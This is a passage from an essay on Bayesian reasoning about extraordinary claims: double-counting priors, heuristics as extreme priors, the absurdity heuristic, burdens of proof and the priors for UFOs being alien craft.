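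Asking for a probability before and after the experiment, or asking about further evidence, is more revealing. A second independent experiment of the same strength should bring the person with the one-in-a-million prior to about even odds, and a third to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Someone who would still say no after any number of such experiments, and can't suggest what else might have produced the results, is following a rule.

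How far people update matters, as well as whether they update. A skeptic who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that faulty equipment produced the result is right to multiply the odds by less than 100, whatever the experimenters calculated. The people in Kopp's urn experiment who saw three blue balls and still gave roughly the base rate had no such reason to discount the evidence. Most people probably fall somewhere between a full update and none, so the test's result is a matter of degree.

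### Counting the prior twice

Another mistake is to count the prior twice. Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 1,024 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The odds are now about 10 to 1 in favour. A listener accepts this but still feels that the claim is extreme, and so divides the odds by 1,024 again. The result is about 1 to 105, so the listener concludes that a claim that is probably true is almost certainly false.

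The prior odds were set at 1 to 1,024 because the claim is extreme, so its extremeness can't also be a reason to lower them. If it were, the lower odds would be more extreme, which would be a reason to lower them again, and the reductions would have no stopping point above zero.

The error is harder to spot when it is spread over a conversation. A reviewer might tell a parapsychologist that telepathy, with odds of a million to one against it, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 million. The parapsychologist then obtains that evidence. If the reviewer replies that the odds against telepathy are still a million to one, she has counted the same improbability twice, because she already used it to set the requirement.

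New information can lower the odds further. If the reviewer learns that researchers in this field often discard failed experiments, she should reduce the likelihood ratio once, and only if she had not already allowed for such practices.

### How an extreme prior becomes a heuristic

The best argument for calling a prior a heuristic is mathematical. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proves that two well-known heuristics are equivalent to Bayesian inference in the limit of an infinitely strong prior.

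One way to guess which of two houses sold for more is to compare them on cues such as living space, number of bedrooms and number of fireplaces. Each cue scores +1 if it favours the house on the left, −1 if it favours the one on the right, and 0 if the houses are equal. Linear regression multiplies each score by a weight for that cue, adds up the results, and picks the house on the left if the total is positive. The tallying heuristic counts how many cues favour each house, which is the same as giving every cue equal weight.

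Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit past sales, meaning those with the smallest total squared error. If there are only a few past sales, it will fit their accidents too. Perhaps the three houses with the most fireplaces happened to have rich and impatient buyers. Ridge regression guards against this by adding a penalty for large weights, so that it minimises

Σ (prediction error)² + θ × Σ (weight)²

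When θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights closer to zero.

A Bayesian can reach the same weights from a prior. Suppose that, before seeing any sales, we expect each weight to lie somewhere on a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation η, and that random noise in the outcomes has standard deviation σ. The most probable weights after seeing the sales are then exactly those that ridge regression gives with

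θ = σ² / η²

A narrow bell curve is a strong prior, since it says that large weights are very unlikely, and it corresponds to a heavy penalty.

As the penalty grows, all the weights shrink towards zero, but a cue that did well in the past keeps a larger weight than one that did badly. Only the proportions between the weights affect which house scores higher, so the better cue still counts for more and the method isn't yet tallying.

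The missing step is to assume that we know each cue's direction. More living space may or may not raise a house's price, but we can be fairly sure that it doesn't lower it. This assumption removes the half of the bell curve on the wrong side of zero. The average of the remaining half is about 0.8η (exactly η√(2/π)) rather than zero. As η shrinks, the prior eventually confines every weight to a range so narrow that past sales can hardly move it. Each weight then settles at the same value, 0.8η, and the model becomes tallying, which weights all cues equally.

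In an example with invented house sales, the better of two uncorrelated cues has correctly predicted which house was more expensive in 90% of past comparisons, and the weaker one in 60%. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many times as much weight the better cue gets as the weaker one.

| Standard deviation of the prior (η) | After 20 comparisons | After 2,000 comparisons |
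|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (regression with known directions) | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 4.0 |
| Approaching 0 (tallying) | 1 | 1 |

After 20 comparisons, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.01 is almost indistinguishable from tallying. After 2,000, it gives the better cue four times as much weight, just as regression does. Tallying would still weight the cues equally after two million comparisons. So the proof doesn't show that priors in general are heuristics. Only the infinitely strong prior behaves like one, because no evidence can change it, as with a prior of zero.

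### Take-the-best and the 20 datasets

The other heuristic, take-the-best, ranks the cues by validity, which is how often each one was right in past comparisons where it favoured one of the houses. It then uses the first cue on the list that distinguishes the two houses and ignores the rest. Validity doesn't account for overlap between cues such as living space and number of bedrooms, which provide much the same information.

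Parpart and colleagues built a second model to reach take-the-best, which learns the directions of the cues from the data. The model makes one copy of the outcome for each cue and can use every cue to predict every copy. The prior penalises only the weights that connect a cue to another cue's copy. With no penalty, the prediction for every copy is the same as in ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, each copy depends only on its own cue, whose weight becomes 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. A cue that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.8, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.2. The model then chooses using the copy whose prediction is furthest from zero. That copy always belongs to the most valid cue that distinguishes the houses, so the model makes the same choice as take-the-best.

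The prior removes the information about how cues overlap, but the model ignores the remaining cues because its last step follows the largest prediction. If that step instead counts how many copies favour each house, the same infinite prior produces tallying.

Parpart and colleagues tested their models on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show how well heuristics perform. The tasks included predicting house prices, how long mammals sleep and which high schools have more dropouts. The models learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and then predicted the rest, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. In the model with known directions, a prior of intermediate strength did best in all 20 datasets, whatever the number of comparisons. They report the same for the second model, although in their appendix they write only that performance "usually"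 peaked at an intermediate strength for take-the-best.

This is less surprising than it may sound, because they tried about twenty strengths, including some close to each extreme, and the best of a range can't do worse than its two ends. They did discover that the best strength was almost never at an end. But they found it by looking at how well each strength predicted the test comparisons, which a person guessing house prices can't do in advance. They acknowledge that the right strength may differ from one subject to another.

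The heuristics still did well against ordinary regression. In the second model, with 10 or 20 comparisons to learn from, tallying beat regression in 11 of the 20 datasets and take-the-best beat it in 18. In the model with known directions, regression came out ahead of tallying, because it could no longer make the mistake of giving a cue the wrong sign. (The researchers took those directions from the full datasets, including the comparisons that the model later had to predict.)

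### Whether ignoring information can help

Many psychologists used to assume that heuristics save effort but reduce accuracy. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that ignoring information can make people more accurate, even when the information is free and time is unlimited. In an earlier analysis of 20 datasets, the take-the-best heuristic used an average of 2.4 cues per comparison and regression used 7.7, yet take-the-best predicted more accurately. When the researchers asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

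Their explanation divides the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

In the statistical sense used here, bias is the difference between the truth and the average of the estimates a method would give over many samples. Variance is how much those estimates change from one sample to the next. A flexible method can have no bias and still predict badly because its variance is high.

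Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. In an imaginary town where the true curve had degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10. The degree-10 curve can take the true shape, which the degree-2 curve cannot, but with 30 noisy observations it also fits the noise.

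They judge a heuristic good or bad only in relation to the environment where people use it, and they don't claim that less information is always better. In one artificial environment, take-the-best had no bias and still lost to a more elaborate version that took account of overlap between cues.

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics often beat regression in small samples, but they disagree about the reason. Ordinary regression has no prior, so a handful of past sales influences its estimates too much. The heuristics do better because those sales distort their estimates less. On this view, the remedy is to give the information less weight, and ignoring it is a crude way to do that.

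This rests on a principle that I. J. Good proved in 1967 for people who maximise expected utility. Free information can't make such a person expect to do worse, because she can look at it and then choose as she would have anyway. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, calls the principle Bayesian lore, and as his title suggests, he thinks Bayesians can also benefit from less information.

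The principle assumes that thinking takes no time or effort and that the person has the right prior. If both are true, Parpart and colleagues have the stronger argument. But someone who has seen ten house sales and has no idea how strong her prior should be may well do better by tallying than by guessing a strength. In that case, Gigerenzer and Brighton's advice is more useful. The two groups disagree partly about whether to compare a heuristic with the best possible method or with the other methods a person could use.

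*Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's evidence that most people rely on these heuristics. Parpart and colleagues suggest that people might be using something closer to their intermediate models, in which case the heuristics would match people's choices only because the heuristics and those models usually predict the same choices.

*The ABC of heuristics*, a more recent paper, connects heuristics to Bayesian inference without requiring an extreme prior. It proposes that many heuristics are versions of approximate Bayesian computation. In this method, one draws a possible explanation from the prior, simulates what it would produce, and keeps the explanation if the simulated result resembles the observed one in some simple respect, such as a count. After many repetitions, the explanations that remain roughly approximate the posterior.

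The paper applies this to an experiment in which people watched the parts of a device switch on at different times and judged which parts caused others to switch on. A model that compared only simple counts matched people's judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics. In such a model, the heuristic is to compare counts and ignore the other details. The prior remains a separate input, which supports distinguishing priors from heuristics.

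### How people arrive at their priors

A prior isn't a heuristic, but people often use heuristics to choose one. They take a base rate from whichever reference class comes to mind, or judge by resemblance, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did. Even Laplace's rule of succession fits the definition of a heuristic, because it ignores everything about an event except how often it has failed to happen.

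Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, recommend another shortcut, adopting the prior that the relevant experts agree on. They want to stop a believer in alien visits from raising his own prior with every unexplained light in the sky. Ufologists agree that aliens are visiting, but Pigliucci and Boudry don't count them as the relevant experts, because they require expertise that scientists in other fields already recognise. In this case, the relevant experts are astronomers.

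This is a shortcut because it uses the experts' conclusion without their reasons. It is sensible for most people, since astronomers know much more than the rest of us about the distances a spacecraft would have to cross. It works badly when the experts have not examined the question, and it can't help the experts themselves, who need another way to arrive at a prior.

Statisticians also take shortcuts, and some admit it. *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (Good, 1971) lists eleven questions on which Bayesians differ, including how precise a person's probabilities are. Good answered that we can often say only that one thing is more probable than another, but that it is convenient to pretend we have exact numbers.

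He justified this with what he called Type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility while allowing for the time and effort that theorising takes. For example, a person may be able to say only that the probability of telepathy is between one in a million and one in a billion. If an experiment has a likelihood ratio of 20, she can use one in a million without refining it, because the posterior will be at most about 1 in 50,000 for any prior in that range. If the likelihood ratio is 10 million, the upper figure gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of telepathy and the lower one gives odds of 100 to 1 against, so it is worth taking the time to estimate the prior more precisely.

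The same check works for any default. A default is harmless when reasonable alternatives lead to the same conclusion, and people can find this out only by trying them. The dispute over Bem's experiments centered on a standard prior for effect sizes that nobody had chosen with precognition in mind, and changing it reversed the conclusion for several of the experiments.

Evidence updates a carelessly chosen prior in the same way as any other. If the prior odds are a thousand times too low, additional evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 will make up for it. But such evidence may be hard to find for extraordinary claims, so a careless choice can determine what a person believes about them for life.

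### Deciding what to investigate

Nobody has time to examine every claim. In the dialogue *Against strong bayesianism*, one character asks whether he should think up as many strange hypotheses as he can, such as that an evil demon is deceiving him, to be more like an ideal Bayesian. The other replies that an ideal Bayesian can consider every hypothesis only because it has infinite computing power, and that people shouldn't waste their time on far-fetched ones.

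Using a low prior to dismiss a claim without examining the evidence is a heuristic. A physicist who throws away a letter about a perpetual-motion machine ignores the forty pages of diagrams inside. She is very probably right to do so, because the diagrams would take a day to read and such letters arrive often.

But the prior can't settle the matter by itself, because the decision also depends on what an investigation would cost and what it might gain. If an investigation would reveal for certain whether a claim is true, it is worth doing when

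P(claim) × value of finding out that it is true > cost of investigating

Suppose that a working free-energy machine would be worth 10 trillion dollars, and that Orbo has a prior of one in a billion. Then it would be worth spending up to 10,000 dollars to find out whether it works. That is plenty for opening the cube with a screwdriver, which its makers did not allow, but not enough for a year of laboratory work. (People can abuse this calculation by promising ever larger benefits, so it is wise to be suspicious of any claim that seems worth investigating only because of the size of the promise.)

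The decision whether to check a claim can change while the prior stays the same, if checking comes to take less time. A mathematician may refuse to read an amateur's 80-page proof of a famous conjecture, but if the amateur supplies a version that a proof checker can read, running it takes very little of her time. She can decide to run it without thinking the proof any more likely to be correct.

Novelty can also be a reason to read an argument. If two claims are equally improbable, but experts have rejected the argument for one many times and have never seen the argument for the other, the new argument is the better one to read because there is more to learn from it, though its novelty doesn't make its conclusion more probable.

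The danger is in later counting a dismissed claim as a refuted one. If nobody has investigated a claim, dismissing it adds no evidence, so its probability should not change. A physicist who remembers the year's forty unread letters as forty more failed machines is treating her decisions about how to spend her time as evidence against such machines.

### Burdens of proof

People who disagree about whether a claim deserves investigation often end up arguing about who has to investigate it. Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish two kinds of burden of proof. An evidential burden depends only on how probable the claim is to begin with, and it falls on whoever defends the less probable side. A prudential burden also depends on whether one mistake, accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, may be worse than the other.

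Criminal courts place a prudential burden on the prosecution because we consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Wrongly declaring a new food additive safe is more dangerous than wrongly declaring it unsafe, so a regulator may ask the manufacturer for evidence of safety even if the additive is probably harmless. Priors still matter in such cases. Pigliucci and Boudry warn that if regulators ignored how unlikely mobile phone radiation is to cause cancer, precaution could paralyse them.

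Pigliucci and Boudry reject the popular rule that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the positive claim, because anyone can turn a positive claim into a negative one by rewording it. Historians who say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in their camps are making a positive claim, but they have supplied overwhelming evidence, and the burden is now on anyone who denies it. A burden can therefore move during a dispute, just as the posterior from one piece of evidence becomes the prior for the next. In Pigliucci and Boudry's example of climate change, it was once reasonable to ask scientists for more evidence that people were causing it, but now those who deny it have to produce evidence.

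On this account, a skeptic may ask for evidence because a claim has a low prior, but may not automatically reject that evidence unless the claim is logically impossible.

Skeptics who refuse to look into UFO sightings seem closed-minded, but those who try to explain every sighting appear to concede that a single unexplained one would be a victory for believers. Pigliucci and Boudry say that up to a tenth of sightings remain unexplained after investigation, which they attribute to investigators having limited time and old sightings leaving few traces.

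The reply is stronger when put in terms of likelihood ratios. Some witnesses will always see an aircraft or a planet too briefly for anyone to identify it later. If we would expect about 5% of sightings to remain unexplained even without alien visitors, then finding that 5% are unexplained is hardly evidence for aliens. A clear photograph of a landed spacecraft would be stronger evidence, because we would be much less likely to get one if there were no alien visitors.

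### A rule that always says no

A person who applies such a filter for long enough may stop noticing that it is a filter. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes a security guard at a pillow shop who checks for robbers whenever he hears a noise. Each time it is the wind, so he eventually stops checking. His new rule, that there are no robbers, is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander points out that the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

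A source can be right this often and still be worth nothing. Suppose the guard hears 100,000 noises in his career and robbers cause 100 of them. Compare the rock with a guard who gets up to look, notices 90% of the robbers, and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless noises.

| | Rock | Guard who looks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 99,900 | 98,991 |
| Robberies noticed | 0 | 90 |
| False alarms | 0 | 999 |
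| Probability of robbers after "no robbers" | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| Probability of robbers after an alarm | There are no alarms | about 1 in 12 |

The rock is right more often than the guard who looks, but accuracy here mostly measures how rare robberies are. The rock's message is equally probable whether or not there are robbers, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and consulting it leaves a person's beliefs unchanged. The guard makes about ten times as many mistakes, but both of his answers are informative.

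Alexander's other characters include a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing, and a skeptic who once investigated strange claims and now just insults the people who make them. He thinks the main harm comes when other people mistake such rules for expertise. In one story, a queen asks a society of volcano experts whether the island's volcano will erupt, which happens in one year out of 1,000. She punishes those who give false alarms and promotes those who confidently say no, and after 500 years every expert is secretly consulting a rock.

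By then the queen may start with a 99.9% probability that there will be no eruption, hear all her experts agree, and raise it to 99.999%. That would be correct if their agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 100. But they would have said the same thing before an eruption, so the ratio is 1 and she should have stayed at 99.9%. She has made the double-counting error again, because the experts' opinions only repeat the prior.

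*Rock is Strong*, by Mowshowitz, partly defends the rock. A guard who remembers that a noise is almost always the wind will waste less time, provided he still gets up when he hears breaking glass or someone shouting "Stop, thief!" Such a guard has a low prior for burglary, and the rock is just a good way to remind him of it.

Mowshowitz also doubts that many such rules are right 99.9% of the time. For a skeptic with one known mistake to be that reliable, she would need to have written 1,000 columns, which would take about ten years at two a week. Dismissing perpetual-motion machines may be that reliable, but dismissing unpopular ideas about COVID drugs is not, because nothing in physics prevents an existing drug from working against a new disease. Alexander's skeptic is wrong about one such drug, fluvoxamine. A rule can have an excellent record because of easy cases and still fail on harder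 ones that only sound similar.

Alexander gives one of these rocks to a forecaster who says that nothing ever changes, and supposes that he gets the best score of anyone. Mowshowitz objects that the first real change would ruin his score. That is true under a logarithmic score but not under the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, and lower is better. If one event in 1,000 occurs, always forecasting 0% gives a score of 0.001 and always forecasting 0.1% gives 0.000999, which is almost the same. A logarithmic score penalises a forecaster according to how little probability he gave to what happened, so a single event that he forecast at 0% would bring an infinite penalty.

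Whether it is acceptable to always answer "no" depends on the burden of checking as well as on how rare the exceptions are. Mowshowitz works this out for Alexander's doctor, who sees about 160,000 patients over forty years and misses three serious cancers, one of them untreatable. Catching the other two would have meant examining about 80,000 people for each, and false alarms would have led to needless worry and treatment. He thinks her patients may have been better off without the examinations.

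A former lifeguard who replied to him estimated that there was about a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone was drowning each time he checked the pool, which he did every 15 to 30 seconds. A rock with "nobody is drowning" written on it would have been right even more often than the doctor. But checking took almost no effort, and the lifeguard and his colleagues pulled a few people out every summer.

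## When a low prior becomes a bias

A low prior becomes a bias when it is systematically too low, so that a person underrates a whole class of claims. Someone who gives an extraordinary claim too low a prior may not discover the mistake for decades. Until then, it is hard to tell whether the prior reflects well-tested physics or just a feeling that the claim is silly, because people dismiss the claim in the same way in both cases.

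### The absurdity heuristic

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of representativeness, since people who use either one judge probability by resemblance. The absurdity heuristic usually works, because eggs don't unscramble themselves and most objects fall when dropped. He gives three conditions under which it misleads people.

The heuristic misleads when a known law should override appearances. Anyone who knows why objects fall can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation even if a balloon falling upwards looks absurd. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was charged with fraud for telling investors that his company would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. His accusers called the idea absurd, but engineers did it two years later.

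A low prior also misleads when people ignore abstract evidence because the conclusion clashes with an everyday rule. Yudkowsky's example is research suggesting that extra spending on medicine has no effect on health overall. People who know that medicine cures the sick may reject this finding without looking at the studies. The studies could still be wrong, but rejecting them unread doesn't show whether they are.

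Finally, the heuristic fails when surface patterns don't last through the period in question. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of most forecasts fifty years ahead, because the future usually looks absurd from the past. He adds that none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A reader replied that nuclear reactions did break the 1850 version, and that physicists saved the law by counting mass as a form of energy. But that revision didn't make free-energy machines like Orbo more plausible. A prior based on a deep law is much safer than one based on surface patterns, though not perfectly safe.

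### Whether "absurd" did worse than "I don't know"

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic did "worse than maximum entropy", and that people would have been better off saying "I don't know". For a yes-or-no question, maximum entropy means giving each answer a probability of 50%.

We can test this with the logarithmic score. Multiplying together the probabilities a forecaster gave to what actually happened gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. Suppose that calling something absurd means giving it a probability of 1%. Whenever it fails to happen, the skeptic had given 99% to the correct answer, which is 1.98 times as much as someone who said 50%. Whenever it does happen, the skeptic had given it 1%, which is one-fiftieth as much. If a fraction f of the absurd things happen, the two forecasters tie when

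1.98^(1 − f) = 50^f

Taking logarithms gives

f = ln 1.98 / (ln 1.98 + ln 50) = 0.683 / 4.595 ≈ 0.149

So the skeptic loses to "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of the things she calls absurd come true. The threshold depends on how strongly she means it:

| Probability meant by "absurd" | Share that must come true before 50% scores better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
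| 1 in a million | 5% |

A skeptic can be badly overconfident without reaching these thresholds. One reader imagined someone who says 1% but is wrong one time in ten. Over ten such forecasts, that person's score is about four times worse than if they had said 10% each time, but still about nine times better than if they had said 50%.

Another reader doubted that more than 15% of absurd-sounding things happened, because the examples that come to mind are a selected sample. We remember radio and nuclear power because they exist, and forget most of the absurd ideas that never came true. He recalled a list of predictions published in 1900, of which perhaps half had more or less come true. That list is also a selected sample, since its writers presumably chose predictions they found believable.

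Nobody seems to have a complete list of what people once considered absurd, so Yudkowsky's claim remains unproved. If it covers every absurd idea, it is probably false, because there are so many. His observation that the future usually seems absurd can be true even if each absurd possibility is unlikely. If 1,000 independent possibilities each have a 1% probability, we should expect about ten to happen. The chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000, so someone could be right to doubt each one but still be very wrong to expect a future without surprises.

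The same reader later said that surface implausibility can be a modest reason to lower a probability. But calling a claim absurd usually means putting its probability below 1% or even 0.1%, and surface implausibility alone can't justify so low a number for a forecast many decades ahead.

### Where the reasons run out

In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander argues that nobody can back every judgment with reasons without eventually relying on a sense of what is absurd. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi project for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader objected that his main argument was that it sounded silly.

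Alexander imagines doing better by calculating that the building would cost ten times its budget. He would then be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could support that assumption by studying Saudi building costs, but then he would be assuming that the Saudis have no amazing secret construction technology. His only argument against such technology is that it would be absurd. Someone who questions every assumption never finishes, so everyone has to trust an intuitive judgement at some point.

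He is right that the chain has to end in an intuition, but some intuitions are much more reliable than others. Suppose that his first impression of a strange building project would be right 90% of the time, while his judgement that no country is hiding a revolution in construction would be right 99.9% of the time. The second intuition would fail a hundredth as often, so it is worth doing the costing to rest the argument on it, provided the other steps are sound.

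When writing for others, Alexander would stop at the first assumption his readers accept. He can simply call Neom absurd if nobody thinks it is a good idea, but mockery is useless if readers disagree. When he was young, a friend recommended a book full of studies supporting ESP. He looked for rebuttals but found only people laughing at the idea, so he didn't learn what was wrong with the studies. He also worries that readers who already doubted Neom will count his agreement as further evidence, even though he only had the same first reaction they did.

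Someone thinking alone can't use other people's agreement to decide when to stop. Alexander suggests parts of what he calls "a mediocre answer". One is to record predictions, since someone is stopping too soon if events they gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time. He also suggests reconsidering a belief when a trusted person asks, and occasionally checking one thoroughly even when it seems certain. If many people make these checks, one of them may catch a mistake that the rest have missed.

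Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why a claim came to one's attention. If he picks the number 282,058 for no reason and wonders whether a random draw from a million will match it, he can dismiss the idea at once. Neom deserves more thought, because the Saudi government has committed $500 billion to it, and he has to explain why it would do that if the project were impossible. He explains it by saying that the king is a megalomaniac and his advisers are afraid to object. Alexander recommends this remedy but dislikes it, because one can invent a discreditable motive for almost anybody. To guard against that, one can ask how often governments announce huge projects that fail, which one could at least count.

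### Priors that protect the way things are

A prior can also be too low because people would find the claim inconvenient. Hanson calls such priors "change-blocking" in *Beware Change-Blocking Priors*. He thinks that many people who say "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" are really reacting to how much would have to change if the claim were true.

He compares this to guarding a warehouse, where the most valuable goods need the strongest locks. Suppose several groups of researchers depend on grants, and each grant depends on some accepted belief. Together they would benefit from a rule that requires more evidence for claims that threaten more funding. People outside the groups may support the rule too, because it saves them from rethinking what they know. The groups can enforce it by excluding anyone who explores alternatives.

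Hanson objects that a claim's consequences are separate from its probability, except where the claim would overturn a well-established deep theory. If bacteria cause ulcers, many doctors have to change their practice, but that was never a reason to think the claim less likely. He adds that claims with large consequences and only moderately low priors are especially good ones to study. His account of why people resist such claims is plausible, but he doesn't measure how often funding is the reason, and a skeptic with an interest in rejecting a claim may also have good grounds for doing so.

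Hanson himself raises a better argument for caution about important claims, and a reader of his post develops it. People who stand to gain from a claim have a stronger motive to fake or select evidence for it. This affects the likelihood ratio rather than the prior. Suppose the chance of faked data is 1 in 1,000 for a dull result and 1 in 50 for a result that would make its discoverer rich. Even if the data are otherwise perfect, they can multiply the odds by at most 1,000 in the dull case and 50 in the lucrative one.

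That is a good reason to want evidence that is hard to fake, such as results from a laboratory with nothing to gain, but it doesn't justify asking for more and more evidence from the same source. It also applies to both sides, since a company whose drug would become obsolete has a motive to produce studies against the replacement. Hanson asks whether honesty is so extraordinary. Usually it isn't, and once an independent team has confirmed a result, the discoverer's motives matter much less.

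### Vindicated claims and failed ones

People who think skeptics are biased often list ideas that scientists once rejected. Hanson lists a dozen, including meteorites, rogue waves, the platypus, continental drift and the bacteria that cause ulcers. Skeptics have their own list of claims that failed. A reader of Yudkowsky's post recalls Sagan's point that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers but also at Bozo the Clown, so being laughed at doesn't show that someone is right.

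| Claim | Why scientists doubted it | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Stones fall from the sky | Nobody knew where they could come from | Thousands fell near L'Aigle in France in 1803, and a physicist investigated |
| Continents move (1912) | Nobody knew of a force that could move them | Magnetic surveys of the sea floor in the 1960s |
| Bacteria cause stomach ulcers (1980s) | Doctors blamed acid and stress, and thought bacteria couldn't live in the stomach | Trials in which antibiotics stopped ulcers from returning |
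| Nuclear fusion works in a jar at room temperature (1989) | It should have produced far more radiation than anyone detected | Most laboratories could not reproduce it |
| Neutrinos, a type of particle, travel faster than light (2011) | It conflicts with relativity | The researchers found a loose cable in their timing system |
| LK-99 is a superconductor at room temperature (2023) | Many similar claims had failed | Other laboratories traced the effects to an impurity |

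Neither list gives a base rate, because people chose the examples after learning how each claim turned out. Hanson lists a dozen vindicated claims but not the total number of comparable claims that scientists dismissed. If they dismissed 60, 12 successes would be 20%, and calling such claims 1% likely would have scored worse than saying 50%. If they dismissed 12,000, the success rate would be 0.1%, and 1% would have been too high. The skeptics' list has the same defect because it includes only famous failures, and most failed claims never reach a newspaper.

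To get a base rate, somebody would have to collect claims when people first made them, record how improbable they seemed, and wait to see which proved true. They would also need to decide which claims are similar enough to count together. The platypus was a strange animal, but its existence broke no law of nature, so the fact that it proved real is weak evidence about faster-than-light neutrinos.

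The individual cases are more informative than the totals. In the neutrino experiment, the particles seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second early, and chance was almost certainly not the explanation. Most physicists still expected a mistake, because there was enormous evidence for relativity and a timing fault could easily produce the result. This low prior was appropriate, and the researchers still published their puzzling result and kept looking for the fault.

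Continental drift is a better example of a prior that was too low. Critics could point out that nobody knew how continents could move, but an unknown mechanism is a weaker reason for doubt than a conflict with a tested law. The claim that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor failed, but it wasn't very extraordinary, because no law forbids such materials. It was sensible for laboratories to spend a few weeks on it, even though the claim failed.

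### Thorstad on UFOs

Thorstad defends the maxim against Hanson and Yudkowsky in *Epistemics* (Thorstad, 2023). He first challenges Hanson's view of UFOs. Hanson estimates that people have reported over 100,000 sightings since 1940, and that about 5% are hard to explain because they have many witnesses, reliable witnesses or physical evidence. In at least a thousand of these, the object also seemed to do things no known aircraft can do. Hanson considers four explanations: mistakes, hoaxes, secret groups on Earth, and visitors from elsewhere. He concludes that the last two deserve substantial weight for some cases.

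Thorstad complains that Hanson hardly argues against the most obvious explanation, that the witnesses were mistaken. Hanson writes that mistakes could explain only a modest fraction of the strong cases, because otherwise the witnesses would have to be close to grossly incompetent. He suggests that anyone who disagrees should pay more attention. Thorstad asks why the same reasoning wouldn't support ghosts and witches. Hanson says he has looked at the best evidence for ghosts and found it much worse, but he doesn't explain in what way.

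Thorstad is right on this point, and Hanson's own figures support him. A thousand cases out of 100,000 is 1%, so one grossly mistaken report in a hundred would be enough to produce them all. That doesn't require many incompetent witnesses, because people who correctly identify what they see in the sky don't report a UFO, so the reports already come from the small minority who were puzzled. Cases with several independent witnesses are harder to explain this way, and they are the best starting point for a defense of Hanson.

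Hanson does have an argument about the prior, in *On UFO As Aliens Priors*. He gives a probability of at least 10% to each of four steps, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

- Rocks carried life to Earth from another star in the cluster where the Sun formed.
- A planet around one of those sibling stars produced a long-lived advanced civilisation long before now.
- That civilisation stopped itself from spreading visibly, and came here to stop us from doing so.
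- While it waits, it causes or allows the sort of encounters that people report.

Multiplying the four gives a prior of at least 1 in 10,000. Hanson points out that courts convict people of attempted murder on far lower priors, since the chance that a given person tries to kill another given person in a given hour is below one in a trillion.

The comparison shows that a low prior alone is not a reason to ignore witnesses. But false accusations could name any of many people and times, while false UFO reports tend to describe the same impossibly moving craft. A witness in court therefore provides stronger evidence than a witness to a UFO, for the same reason that a lottery number printed in a newspaper is believable.

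The 10% figures are also fragile. A reader objected to the last one, arguing that we don't know what aliens want and they could do so many other things that any particular behaviour should be very improbable. Hanson replied that human societies often behave in puzzling ways, so we shouldn't be confident about what aliens would do. That is true, but it supports the reader's point at least as well as Hanson's. If each of the four probabilities were 1% instead of 10%, the prior would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

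Sandberg (2021), in *How to calculate the odds that an alien spaceship has been spotted*, describes someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 50% after the American military released some footage. That requires a likelihood ratio of 99, though most of the footage showed something blurry moving strangely. *Forget the Pentagon Report, math can tell us if aliens exist*, The Next Web's version of the same article, starts from about one in a billion because intelligent life seems to be very rare. This prior is 100,000 times lower than Hanson's, so the same evidence could convince Hanson and leave Sandberg almost unmoved. Neither prior is obviously a bias, since both come with reasons that others can examine.

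Official investigations haven't supplied such evidence. Tucker's *Pentagon report* (2024) describes an American review that found no sign of aliens in decades of sightings. The Pentagon began publishing its files in 2026, and Brown's *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators had found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial technology, though hundreds of cases remained unresolved. CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026) covers a sixth release in September. As with the unexplained sightings that Pigliucci and Boudry discuss, we should expect many unresolved cases whether or not aliens have visited.

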